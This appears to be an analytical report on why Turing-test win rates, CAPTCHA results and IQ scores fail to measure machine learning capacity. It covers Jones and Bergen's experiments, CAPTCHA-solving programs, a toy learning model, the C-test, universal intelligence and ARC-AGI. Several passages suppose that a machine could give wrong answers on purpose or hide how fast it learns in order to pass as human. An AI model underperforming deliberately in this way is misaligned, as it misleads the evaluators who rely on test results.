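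In Jones and Bergen's recent three-party experiments, ELIZA won 18% of five-minute games with undergraduates, 27% with Prolific participants, and 17% of 15-minute games with a new Prolific group. Some of this variation is chance, because each figure comes from a limited number of games. ELIZA's 22% in 2023 came from a two-party test in which real people were judged human 66% of the time. A machine that did as well as a person would have scored 66% in that test but 50% in the three-party one, so the 22% isn't directly comparable with the later figures.

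Researchers could report how far each model's win rate exceeds ELIZA's, which would correct for some differences between groups of interrogators. But ELIZA is a less steady reference than the melting point of ice, because its win rate can change as people get used to newer, politer systems, even though the program stays the same.

### When more knowledge lowers the score

In the Turing test, a machine's pass rate rises with its knowledge up to a point and then falls, so the same rate could mean that the machine knows too little or too much to seem human. A thermometer would be useless for the same reason if its liquid rose until the room reached 20 degrees and then began to fall, because a reading of 15 could mean a cool room or a very hot one.

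Suppose an interrogator asks both witnesses the same twenty quiz questions. The interrogator knows that people get about ten right, and so picks the witness whose score is closer to ten as the human. The human gets eight. A machine that gets two right will lose and one that gets ten right will win, so knowing more helps up to that point. But a machine that gets all twenty right will lose too.

The third machine could win by giving ten wrong answers on purpose, but its result would then be identical to that of a machine that knew only ten of the answers. We can't tell from the interrogator's verdict whether a machine is at the human level or knows far more and is good at hiding it.

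Real interrogators do something similar when they take a gap in a witness's knowledge as a sign of a human, or judge a Shakespeare expert to be a machine for knowing too much. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that a human reference is "useless below and beyond this level". That seems right for machines above the human level but too strong for machines below it. LLaMa's persona did much better than ELIZA, and part of the reason must be that LLaMa can hold a conversation.

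GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% shows only that its persona was convincing, not that it has more ability than people, even though the rate is well above the 50% that a typical person would get. If a later model scored 80%, it might know more than GPT-4.5, or it might just have a better persona.

### CAPTCHAs are chosen for the gap

CAPTCHAs avoid some of these problems. Software marks the answers, so the score doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, and a researcher can easily run thousands of puzzles. The share of puzzles that a program solves is also a graded score. But designers chose the puzzles because people solved them better than the programs of the day did, not because they measure some ability.

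Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) explain in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that the difficulty of a task for machines is a poor guide to whether it distinguishes more intelligent people from less intelligent ones. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the tests have in common the *g* factor. A test's *g* loading is how strongly its results correlate with that factor. Completing a number series has a high *g* loading, yet simple programs can do it. Reading distorted letters presumably has a very low one, since people hardly need to think about it, but programs failed at it for years.

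Designers also discard a CAPTCHA once programs can solve it, so programs will always do badly on the newest and hardest ones, however much they improve. Similarly, if a teacher removed every question that most of the class had learned to answer, the pupils could learn a great deal over the year without their average mark going up. Legg and Hutter's "fundamental" property excludes tests that change in this way.

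If researchers gave programs the same puzzles every year, the scores would be comparable, but only until programs solved nearly all of them. Four of the leading models in the HLL benchmark already score 100% on distorted text, so those puzzles can no longer distinguish them.

Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, remark that we hesitate to call a program generally intelligent when it breaks a complex CAPTCHA. We should be just as hesitant to infer that one program is more intelligent than another from the fact that it solves more CAPTCHAs.

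### A program that passed IQ tests

Giving machines IQ tests doesn't solve the problem, even though these tests give a graded score, don't require anyone to judge a conversation, and give fairly stable results when the same person retakes them. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) showed why.

Their program was an undergraduate project that took about a quarter of a semester's work, with about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. It looked for keywords such as "next" and "sequence" to identify the type of question, then applied a fixed method for that type. For a number series, it checked for patterns such as a constant difference, a constant ratio, or each number being the sum of the previous two. For a puzzle such as "wi..nt", which asks for letters that complete one word and begin another, it searched its word list for letters that fit, such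 as "re", which makes "wire" and "rent".

On twelve IQ tests, the program averaged 96, close to the human average of 100. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on nine of them, but only 59, 60 and 84 on the other three, which relied more on language and general knowledge. This spread is a reason for caution about treating the average as a quantity of ability, since Sanghi and Dowe note that it would be odd for a person to score above 120 on one IQ test and below 50 on another.

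The program also needed help to take the tests, so 96 is a generous figure. Sanghi and Dowe rewrote most of the questions into a format it could read. For picture questions, which it couldn't handle at all, they gave it the score that random guessing would earn on average. Even a much lower score would have been absurd for a program that could only answer a few types of puzzle.

This doesn't make IQ tests invalid for people. As Legg and Hutter explain, the tests rely on the assumption that the test taker isn't just a collection of special methods for answering IQ questions. Because that assumption is safe for a person, a few types of question can stand in for many abilities. The assumption can fail for a machine, just as a chess program's skill at chess isn't a sign of wider ability.

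IQ scores also depend on a comparison with other people. A score of 100 means average for one's age group, but Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that there is no such thing as an average machine. We also can't assume that a machine that answers hard questions could answer easy ones, because someone could write a program that answers only the hard ones.

In 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, offered to have a new set of IQ tests made for IBM's Watson, which had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* He thought a computer could count as truly intelligent only if it passed tests its programmers had not seen in advance. Such tests would defeat a program that relied on knowing the question types. But Dowe and Hernández-Orallo expected that programmers would then improve their programs and the psychologists would look for new questions that machines couldn't answer,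 which would turn the IQ test into a sophisticated CAPTCHA.

Later programs mostly had the same weakness as Sanghi and Dowe's. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues surveyed about thirty programs that took intelligence tests and found very few that could handle more than one kind of test. They recommended testing machines on many different problems, with new examples generated each time, and warned against programs that simply recognise each type of problem and pass it to a specialised solver.

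Current language models can do a wide range of tasks, so it is more plausible for them than for narrow programs that success at one task goes with success at others. But researchers have to check this by testing many models on many tasks, and can't infer it from what they know about people. Sanghi and Dowe think Turing's format is harder for a program than an IQ test because an interrogator can take earlier answers into account, but that added difficulty doesn't put the resulting win rate on a scale of ability.

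### What the numbers do measure

Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a measure of "substitutability", meaning whether a system can stand in for a real person without the other party noticing. This term describes a win rate better than "intelligence" or even "humanlikeness" does. It also explains why the win rate should change with the instructions and the people involved. Similarly, the share of shopkeepers who accept a forged banknote depends on how carefully they look as well as on the quality of the forgery, and the share would probably differ among bank tellers.

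GPT-4.5's win rate should therefore be reported with the conditions of the test. Interrogators recruited through Prolific held text chats of up to five minutes with a stranger and with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to act as an introverted young person. They judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 76% of the time. A bank worried about impostors could use this figure, but one from its own customers would be better, since LLaMa's win rate differed by 19 points between two groups of interrogators.

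Jones and Bergen also suggest that machines able to replace people in conversation could automate jobs. Their win rates are weaker evidence for this, because most jobs involve more than seeming human for five minutes. Even if customers can't tell whether a support agent is a person, the agent still has to issue their refunds.

A program's success rate on a CAPTCHA is a similar but narrower figure, the share of attempts in which the program passes a particular check meant for people. A website owner deciding whether to replace the puzzle needs that number and doesn't need to know whether the program can do anything else.

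## Learning capacity and why neither test estimates it

A system's learning capacity is how much its skill on unfamiliar material improves with a given amount of experience. To measure it, a researcher has to choose a class of tasks, such as reading new alphabets, and an amount of experience, such as twenty labelled examples. The researcher picks alphabets the system hasn't met and tests it on each one before and after giving it the twenty examples. The average gain is the system's learning capacity for that class and amount of experience. The same system might gain a lot on alphabets and very little on card games.

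Skill is the score on one of those tests, while learning capacity is the difference between the scores on two of them. Prior knowledge affects the score a learner gets before seeing the first example. A retired doctor may know far more medicine than a first-year student and still be slower to learn a new branch of it.

If engineers rewrite a program whenever its task changes, its scores improve even though the engineers, not the program, did the learning. Chollet considers an engineer who studies one kind of IQ question, works out a solution and writes it as a program. He thinks such a program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write out a proof. So nobody may change the program between the two tests except by giving it the agreed examples.

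### Learning in training and learning in conversation

A language model can learn in two ways. In training, software uses a vast amount of text to adjust the model's billions of parameters. These normally stay fixed while people use the model, but it can still learn within a conversation because each reply depends on what the user has written so far. If a user explains the rules of an invented card game, the model may be able to play it a few messages later. A new conversation usually starts without those rules, unless the software has saved them.

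A system can learn well during training but poorly afterward, or the reverse. A language model needs far more training text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but once trained, it may learn a simple rule from two examples. The network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to read CAPTCHAs learned well from millions of images, but after training, users could not teach it a new letter by showing it an example.

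Interrogators in a Turing test talk to a model only after it has been trained. They could in principle find out how well it learns from them during the conversation, but they can't tell how much text was needed to train it.

### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill

In 1968 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined AI as making machines do tasks "that would require intelligence if done by humans". Chollet contrasts this with a definition based on the views of another pioneer, John McCarthy, in which machines must do tasks they have never seen or been prepared for. A program that passes a Turing test or solves a CAPTCHA could satisfy the first definition while falling far short of the second.

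Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) restates his definition as the speed at which a system acquires new skills, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needs. If two systems reach the same level of skill on the same new task, the one that needed less of these is the more intelligent. Chollet also considers how much the task differs from what the system has met before and how wide a range of tasks it can learn.

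He illustrates the difference between skill and efficiency with a simple learning program. It stores situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and makes the move stored with it. Its developers can make it play as well as they like by storing enough situations, but it never gets better at handling situations unlike those in its memory.

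Chollet thought the deep-learning systems of 2019 were much like this program. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions within days found reliable ways to beat it. Current language models fit his description less well, since they can often follow instructions for a task that someone has just made up.

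In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skill, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. That seems right. A person who can no longer form lasting memories may still reason very well about what they already know, and few people would call them unintelligent. Learning capacity is still worth knowing about, even if it is only one part of intelligence.

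### One score and three unknowns

A system's skill at a task depends on what it knew beforehand, how much experience it has had, and how much it learns from each bit of experience. A Turing test or a CAPTCHA measures the skill once. The interrogator or website owner usually doesn't know what the developers built in or what the system was trained on. Many combinations of prior knowledge, experience and learning rate would produce the same score, so nobody can infer the learning rate from the score.

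A toy model shows the problem in numbers, although no real system would follow it exactly. Suppose that

skill = 1 − exp(−(*p* + *r n*)),

where *n* is the number of examples the system has had, *p* is what it knew about the task before the first of them, and *r* is its learning rate. Skill runs from 0 to 1, and each further example adds less than the one before.

System A has *p* = 3 and *r* = 0, because its developers wrote in the answers and it can't learn. System B started with *p* = 0, has *r* = 0.03, and has seen 100 examples. In both cases *p* + *r n* is 3, so both have a skill of 0.95. Both systems then get a new task that neither knows anything about, and we assume that their learning rates stay the same.

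| | Old task | New task, no examples | New task, 50 examples | New task, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System B | 0.95 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

A second observation is enough to recover the rate. The formula can be rearranged as −ln(1 − skill) = *p* + *r n*. If a system has skill *s*₁ after *n*₁ examples and *s*₂ after *n*₂, subtracting one equation from the other removes *p* and leaves

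*r* = [ln(1 − *s*₁) − ln(1 − *s*₂)] / (*n*₂ − *n*₁).

For System B on the new task, the two logarithms at 50 and 100 examples are −1.5 and −3, so *r* is 1.5/50, or 0.03. For System A, both logarithms are zero, so *r* is also zero. The only example count in the formula is the number given between the two tests, so a researcher who supplies those examples can find the rate without knowing anything about the system's earlier training.

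Learning capacity is easier to measure on a task the system is bad at. Another 50 examples of the old task would raise System B's skill only from 95% to 98.9%, a difference that a test of 100 questions could easily miss. The first 50 examples of the new task raise its skill from 0% to 78%.

Playing more Turing test games doesn't provide the second observation, because a language model normally begins each game with no memory of the last. A thousand games would give a precise estimate of its skill at a single point on the curve. The same is true of a program that solves a thousand CAPTCHAs without changing between them.

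CaptchaArena tested its small open model before and after training it on 12,000 puzzles, which gives two observations of one system. In the toy model, the small model's improvement corresponds to a learning rate of about 0.00009 per puzzle. CaptchaArena tested the best commercial model only once, so although its score was similar to the small model's score after training, its learning rate could be zero or very high.

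### A CAPTCHA solver that needed few examples

In 2017 Dileep George and colleagues at the AI company Vicarious described in *Science* a program that could read distorted text after seeing a handful of undistorted letters. Vicarious (2013) had already announced success rates of up to 90% on several companies' CAPTCHAs.

George's program, the Recursive Cortical Network, breaks each example letter into contours and the points where they meet, and stores how these parts fit together. It represents a letter's outline separately from its surface, so a change of texture has little effect. Connections between neighbouring pieces of an outline let it bend without breaking. When letters run together, the program looks for the combination that best explains the whole image. For example, a few strokes may look like an "m" by themselves, but the rest of the word makes more sense if they are "un".

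In *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) explain that they chose CAPTCHAs because people can solve a new style without training on it. They wanted to see whether a program could do something similar.

Vicarious's *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reports that one version of the program solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHA puzzles, 64.4% of BotDetect's, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. Axios's *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do* adds that the program had five training examples per character for reCAPTCHA, and that people solved 87.4% of those puzzles. According to *This Machine Kills CAPTCHAs*, a news article, the researchers also trained a more conventional neural network for comparison. The table includes Google's 2013 network, although Google tested it on a different set of puzzles.

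| Solver | Accuracy on reCAPTCHA text | Training material |
|---|---|---|
| George's program | 66.6% | Five clean examples per character |
| Comparison network | 89.9% | 2.3 million images |
| Google's 2013 network | 99.8% | Millions of CAPTCHA images |
| People | 87.4% | Years of ordinary reading |

George's program was the least accurate of the three, but it needed far less training material than either network. The accuracies alone don't show this difference. A website owner who looked only at whether each program broke the CAPTCHA would learn even less, because the researchers counted a CAPTCHA as broken once a program could solve 1% of the puzzles, and all three programs did.

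The size of the difference depends on the comparison. Five examples of each of the 52 capital and small letters would be 260 images, and the comparison network had nearly 9,000 times as many. According to the news article, other leading networks would need training sets 50,000 times larger, or about 13 million images, which fits the "millions" that Goodfellow and colleagues reported. None of these ratios is a direct comparison, because George's program learned from single clean letters and the networks learned from whole images.

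A better-matched comparison used text in photographs instead of CAPTCHAs. Axios reports that a deep-learning system needed roughly 300 times as much data as George's program to reach about the same accuracy, or slightly higher. This resembles the toy model, in which two systems have nearly the same score but very different histories.

The networks' higher scores also depended on the puzzles staying the same. The comparison network's accuracy fell sharply when the researchers put slightly more space between the letters, while George's program kept working. The company made these test images itself, but other researchers found a similar weakness. *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) describes networks trained on artificial CAPTCHAs, which a program could generate in any quantity. They were extremely accurate on the styles they had trained on but brittle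 on others. The researchers made them more robust by improving the generator, so the people who wrote the generator deserve some of the credit.

The designers of the Recursive Cortical Network also optimised it by hand for a single style of CAPTCHA, which raised its accuracy to as much as 90%, about the same as the comparison network's. A website owner couldn't have told from the new score whether the program had become better at learning or its designers had spent more time on it.

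### Whether built-in structure should count

George's program had few examples, but its designers had built in assumptions about objects, such as that outlines are mostly continuous and that shape is separate from surface. Vicarious calls these assumptions "scaffolding" and compares them to the structure that evolution has given the brain.

George and colleagues argue that efficient learning depends on assumptions of this kind. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which they take to show that no single method can learn efficiently on every problem. A method that assumes more about its subject has less to learn but suits fewer subjects. They suggest that people's assumptions make QR codes, the square black-and-white patterns that phones scan, hard for us to recognise or remember. A neural network without those assumptions can learn to tell the codes apart. A comparison of learning capacity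 that used QR codes might therefore give the opposite result to one that used letters.

In the toy model, the scaffolding increases *r* on letters more than it increases *p*. The program starts with no information about what an "A" looks like, but it needs only five examples to learn it. By the definition of learning capacity used here, it learns letters quickly, whatever the reason. Chollet's definition discounts the built-in structure, so the program gets less credit than the number of examples suggests. The first definition is more useful for choosing a program to read a newly discovered script, while Chollet's is better for judging how much of the work the program did itself.

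Similarly, people who learn to recognize an animal from very few examples might not learn equally fast about something completely unfamiliar. Popular Science's *Software Learns To Crack CAPTCHAs* quotes Scott Phoenix, George's co-founder, as saying that "Humans don't get 10,000 examples of a deer or a snake" before they know what one is. A child who sees a first deer has usually seen dogs, cats and cows already, and has inherited a visual system that evolved among animals, which may be why one example is enough.

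### Teaching the witness a new rule

The best objection to this is that nothing in Turing's rules prevents an interrogator from making up a rule, teaching it to the witness and checking whether the witness has understood.

Suppose the interrogator says that in an invented language "taso" means "house" and "tataso" means "houses", while "miru" means "river" and "mimiru" means "rivers", and then asks for the plural of "pelo". A witness who has worked out the rule will answer "pepelo". The interrogator can then introduce an exception for words that begin with a vowel and see whether the witness applies it. The witness can't have met this language before, and the interrogator knows exactly how many examples the witness has had. Asking one question before the lesson and another after it gives the two observations that the toy model requires. A CAPTCHA doesn't allow this, because the visitor can't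 talk with the grader.

As the objection says, a Turing test can include a measurement of learning. But the information comes from the lesson and the two questions, and the interrogator could give the same lesson to a machine with no human witness present. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe a 1990s proposal, offered as a reply to Searle's Chinese Room, that put a learning test inside the Turing test. The subject had to work out general rules during the conversation. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues consider the proposal important mainly because researchers could define this ability mathematically and test it separately, which would make the imitation game unnecessary.

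The verdict also omits how many examples each witness needed to learn a rule, because the interrogator reports only which witness is human. Suppose the human witness needs four examples. A machine that needs forty will look like a machine, and so will one that always learns from a single example. If the faster machine pretends to be confused until the fourth example, it may be judged human. The win rate then combines these games with others that interrogators decided by slang or small talk, so nobody could work out the number of examples from it.

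Interrogators rarely try to teach anything in a short game. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk, and they sent so few messages that a question, a lesson and a second question would have used up most of a five-minute game.

Block's lookup table would also pass this kind of test, answering "pepelo" even though nothing in it has changed. In the toy model's terms, the interrogator wrongly assumes that *p* is zero. This is a good objection to the claim that such a test guarantees learning, but a much weaker one when applied to real machines, which can't store such a table. If a language model correctly applied a dozen newly invented rules, the natural explanation would be that it had worked them out from the examples.

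In practice, a rule that an interrogator invents may be less new than the interrogator thinks. Some real languages form plurals by repeating part of a word, and a language model's training data could include descriptions of them. The model might then answer "pepelo" after one example because the pattern was already in that data. Measuring learning requires choosing rules more carefully than an interrogator usually can in the middle of a chat.

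### What a much longer test would add

Jones and Bergen have suggested tests that last for hours. In that time, an interrogator could teach a witness an unfamiliar board game, play it repeatedly and record the results after five, ten and twenty games. The resulting learning curve would be more informative than one question about plurals, because a board game takes longer to learn and can be played more or less well.

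A test that lasted several days could also show whether the witness remembers what it learned. A person who learns a game on Monday usually still knows the rules on Tuesday. A language model whose parameters don't change can use Monday's lesson on Tuesday only if the software gives it the text of that lesson or notes about it. A five-minute Turing test is very unlikely to reveal this difference.

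The extra hours help only if interrogators use them to teach, and the long Finnish games contained very few questions of any kind. A full day of small talk would be a harder test of consistency but would give little evidence about learning.

If skilled interrogators spent hours teaching the machine and it still passed, we could conclude that it learned their lessons at least roughly as well as the human witnesses, since the interrogators would probably have noticed otherwise. This would set a lower limit on its capacity to learn those lessons, and it would be a much more impressive result than any pass so far. It would not set an upper limit, because the machine might be hiding how quickly it learns. Nor would it show how efficiently the machine learned in training, because a model that had needed a thousand books could perform the same as one that had needed a billion.

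### Turing's child machine

In the last section of his 1950 paper, Turing proposed that programmers who wanted to imitate an adult mind should write a program that imitates a child's mind and then educate it. He said an adult mind results from its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. In this report, the initial state includes built-in knowledge, and "experience" covers both education and other experience.

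Turing expected the initial state to be simple. In a passage that Chollet quotes, he compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." If he was right, the programmers would have little to write, and the machine would learn the rest by being taught. Chollet thinks that both this view and the opposite one, that the mind is a collection of special-purpose programs, are probably wrong. George's program is also some evidence against Turing's view, because it used a good deal of built-in mechanism to learn letters from so few examples.

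Training a language model resembles Turing's plan in one respect, since developers write a fairly general program and most of its abilities come from experience. This training is very inefficient by human standards, because children learn to talk from far fewer words.

In Turing's plan, the machine learns first, and the imitation game then tests the result. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues write that the game is "not especially good at detecting learning ability during the test". Since Turing regarded learning as an essential part of intelligence, they take this as further evidence that he didn't mean the game as an actual test of intelligence.

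They are right about the game, but their conclusion about Turing doesn't follow. He may have thought that only a machine that had learned a great deal could play well, in which case the game wouldn't need to test learning separately. In the same way, a driving examiner assumes that candidates had to learn to drive and doesn't ask how many lessons they took.

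## Tests that try to measure learning

Estimating learning capacity requires unfamiliar material, controlled experience and repeated testing. Comparing weak systems with strong ones also requires material graded by difficulty, because a weak system learns nothing from very hard material and a strong one has little left to learn from easy material. Researchers have proposed several tests that meet some of these requirements, and an early one was an addition to the Turing test.

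### Compression as a sign of learning

*A computational extension to the Turing Test* (Dowe and Hajek, 1997) proposed the learning test mentioned earlier, in which the witness must work out general rules. A witness that has found a rule can describe the data more briefly than one that hasn't, so the test can measure success by how much the witness compresses the data.

Suppose an interrogator sends 1,000 digits that alternate between 1 and 0, apart from three mistakes. A witness who sees the pattern can reply that the message is "10" written 500 times, with errors at places 57, 310 and 822, while one who doesn't can only repeat all 1,000 digits. The first reply states a rule and lists the exceptions, and its length gives a score that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

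Hernández-Orallo and Dowe report that one aim of the proposal was to "completely dismiss" Searle's Chinese Room. The reasoning is presumably that the man in the room follows rules someone else has prepared, while this test requires the subject to find new ones. But a program can also look for patterns, so Searle could put its instructions in the room, and the man would then compress Chinese text without understanding any of it.

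The proposal, like a lesson in an invented language, goes part of the way toward estimating a witness's capacity to learn. But the score measures only how well the witness did on one set of data. Zip software would compress the alternating digits very well, yet it never gets better at compressing data. Dowe and Hajek's position was more modest than the reply to Searle suggests, since they considered the ability to infer rules necessary for intelligence but possibly not sufficient.

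### The C-test

At about the same time, José Hernández-Orallo independently designed the C-test (the C stands for "comprehension"), which involves no conversation. The subject sees a series of letters, as in many IQ tests, and has to say which letter comes next. The new part was a mathematical way to grade the items.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A program can print 1010101010101010 with a short loop, so the string's complexity is low. Sixteen digits from coin tosses usually have no description shorter than the digits themselves.

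Nobody can calculate this quantity for every string. A short program may run for a very long time before it prints anything, and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever finish. The C-test therefore uses a variant that the computer scientist Leonid Levin devised:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of [length of *p* + log₂(running time of *p*)],

where *p* ranges over all the programs that print x, and the running time is the number of steps. Doubling the running time counts as much as adding one bit to the program. A computer can find this value by searching. Once it has a program with a total of 20, any better program must be shorter than 20 bits and finish within 2^20 steps, or about a million, so the search has to end.

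One of the easier items, with a complexity of 9, is

a, d, g, j, …

Each letter comes three places after the one before, so the answer is "m". A harder item, with a complexity of 12, is

a, a, z, c, y, e, x, …

Two series alternate here. The first, third, fifth and seventh letters are a, z, y and x, which run backwards through the alphabet. The letters between them are a, c and e, which move forward two places at a time. The next letter belongs to the forward series, so the answer is "g".

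A common complaint about such items is that any series can continue in many ways. Someone could answer "a" to the easier one, reasoning that the four letters repeat, but a program for that rule has to store all four letters. Hernández-Orallo used only series whose shortest explanation fitted every letter and had no alternative of similar complexity, so each item has a right answer that doesn't depend on the examiner's taste.

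People's scores on the C-test correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. The plan was to test machines as well, but then Sanghi and Dowe's small program did well on IQ tests by recognising common question types. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concede that fairly simple programs can cheat on the C-test in the same way.

The C-test has a proper scale of difficulty, and a computer can generate new items for it. It is less useful for estimating learning capacity, because the subject gives only one answer per series. A correct "g" could come from someone who worked out the rule from seven letters or from someone who had already seen a hundred interleaved series. In 2000, Hernández-Orallo suggested that examiners could set the exercises one at a time and give the correct answer after each guess, mainly so that subjects without language could take part. This would also have let examiners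 see whether the guesses improved.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter extended the idea from series to environments, in which the subject's choices affect what happens next. They call the subject an agent. On each turn the environment provides an observation and a reward, and the agent chooses an action. In *Universal Intelligence*, they collected experts' informal definitions of human intelligence, picked out the essential features, and turned them into a formula:

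Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the intelligence of the agent π. μ is an environment, and Σ sums the results for every environment that a program could generate. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and no environment may offer more than 1.

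In Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's example, a ball appears at random in one of three cells each round, and the agent presses one of three buttons. Pressing the matching button earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. An agent that always presses the same button is right a third of the time, so its V is 1/3. An agent that always matches the ball gets 1. An agent that guesses for three rounds before it works out the rule can expect (7/8 × 1/3) + 1/8, or about 0.42. If the shortest program for this environment has 10 bits, the formula multiplies each of these values by 1/1,024 before adding it to that agent's total.

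Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it usually has to learn. In the example, an agent that learns faster scores higher, but one whose designers had built in the rule would score 1 without learning anything.

The formula can't be used as a test as it stands, because it includes infinitely many environments, each of which goes on forever, and K is not computable. Legg and Hutter accept that it isn't a practical test.

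The result also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure program length. Changing the language changes a string's complexity by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can run in another with a translator attached. A 100-bit translator hardly matters for strings with a complexity of a million bits, but it can completely reorder environments whose programs are shorter than ten bits. Half the total weight might go to one environment under one language and to a quite different environment under another.

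Most of the weight also goes to extremely simple environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the roughly 16 environments with a complexity of 4 or less would have about 95% of it, and the 256 with a complexity of 8 or less would have 99.6%. On many reference machines, one of these environments would give the same observation and the same reward forever, so every agent would score the same in it. An agent could get nearly the highest possible score by handling a few trivial cases, and a brilliant agent that was careless with them would do badly.

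Giving more weight to complex environments wouldn't entirely solve this, because a complex environment isn't always hard. Suppose all the interesting parts of an environment lie behind one particular sequence of ten left-or-right choices. An agent that moves at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding them, and will otherwise see something very simple.

Universal intelligence is defined to cover unfamiliar material and has a scale of complexity. But it isn't an estimate of learning capacity, partly because nobody can calculate its value and partly because V combines what an agent already knew with what it learned.

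### The anytime test

In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe turned this definition into a practical test that can be stopped at any time. They used a computable measure of complexity, similar to the one in the C-test. They limited the test to environments where the agent can always affect its later rewards and where random choices average zero reward. Rewards run from −1 to 1, so a score of 0 means the agent does no better than chance.

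The examiner may know nothing about the agent, which could be a person, an ape or a very fast program. The test therefore starts with the lowest complexity level, 1, and a session of one microsecond. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose an environment at about the current level that the agent hasn't met.
2. Let the agent act in it until the session ends, and record its average reward.
3. Multiply the level by 1 + reward/2.
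4. Make the next session half as long again.

At level 4, an average reward of 0.5 would raise the level to 5, and a reward of −0.5 would lower it to 3. The final score is the average reward over all the environments.

A person can't do anything in a microsecond, so they score zero in the early sessions. But the sessions lengthen quickly. The first 35 take about three seconds altogether, the 36th lasts about a second and a half, and the 47th lasts about two minutes. Speed matters a lot if the examiner stops the test early, since a person could score zero while a fast program scored well, but it matters less the longer the test runs.

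Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also tried to prevent cheating. An agent can't memorise an environment, because it never meets the same one twice. It could fail on purpose to get easier environments, but the difficulty falls only if it earns negative rewards, which count towards its score.

This design comes much closer to measuring learning capacity than the Turing test does, because the material is new in each session, the examiner controls the time, and the difficulty doesn't depend on what people find hard. But each session produces only a single average, so an agent that already knew a good strategy could get the same result as one that found it quickly. Comparing rewards from the beginning and end of each session would help to tell them apart.

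### A trial with people and a simple program

Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and their colleagues then built a simplified version. According to the anYnt project's page, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, the ultimate goal is to measure higher animals, people and machines with one universal test. *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial with 20 people from a university department and a program called Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is in each situation and adjusts the estimate after every reward.

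Each test had seven environments of three to nine connected cells. The player moved from cell to cell, and so did two characters called Good and Evil, which left positive and negative rewards behind them. Both characters followed repeating patterns, and people saw them only as neutral symbols, so a player had to find out which was which and then predict where Good would go. The smallest environment allowed 20 moves and the largest 80.

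People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant, but the two may still have differed, since the published test statistic implies a 95% interval from about 0.05 in people's favour to about 0.09 in the program's. Both did worse when the patterns were more complex, so the scale of difficulty worked to some extent.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues treated the similar scores as a problem with the test, since they didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent. They thought the environments were too simple and gave players too little chance to build on what they had learned. Good and Evil also never reacted to the player, which made the task easier for the program. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, by Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, adds that the prototype didn't adapt its difficulty to the subject. The trial therefore didn't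 test the most distinctive part of the 2010 design.

Their conclusion is right if the test was meant to measure general intelligence. If it was meant to measure learning on this class of tasks within 80 moves, the scores might be roughly correct. A simple program may well learn to follow a repeating pattern as quickly as a person.

But the program also had help from the researchers, who chose two of its settings by trying 400 combinations on similar environments, with 1,000 sessions for each combination and 10,000 steps per episode. If each session was a single episode, that is four billion steps of practice, compared with 350 in the test. The program didn't remember any of those environments, but the researchers had used them to decide how it would learn. The people had no such preparation, though they had a lifetime of other experience.

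Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe a different test that includes learning speed. The agent plays matching pennies as the predictor against simple programs, ordered by their number of internal states. It gets time to learn each opponent's habits before scoring begins. Its main score is the highest level at which it can beat every opponent, and the test also records how fast it learned. This is closer to what the toy model requires, but it covers only one game. It also stops working if players can make truly random choices, because then each wins half the rounds in the long run.

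### ARC-AGI

Chollet published his own set of puzzles in 2019, along with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. A foundation called ARC Prize now runs the series, which has reached its third version. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule, such as filling every closed shape with red, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then has to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes this as a test of passive intelligence, because the solver can't do anything to get more information.

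Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must learn from only a few examples. The designers also try to limit the prior knowledge required. Solvers need basic concepts that people acquire very early, such as what an object is, but no language or facts about the world.

Programs have improved quickly on these puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a system by Yi-Chia Chen won that year's contest on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, with 91.25%. The previous year's winner scored 24.03%. According to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), the puzzles were hidden, so Chen couldn't have prepared answers to them.

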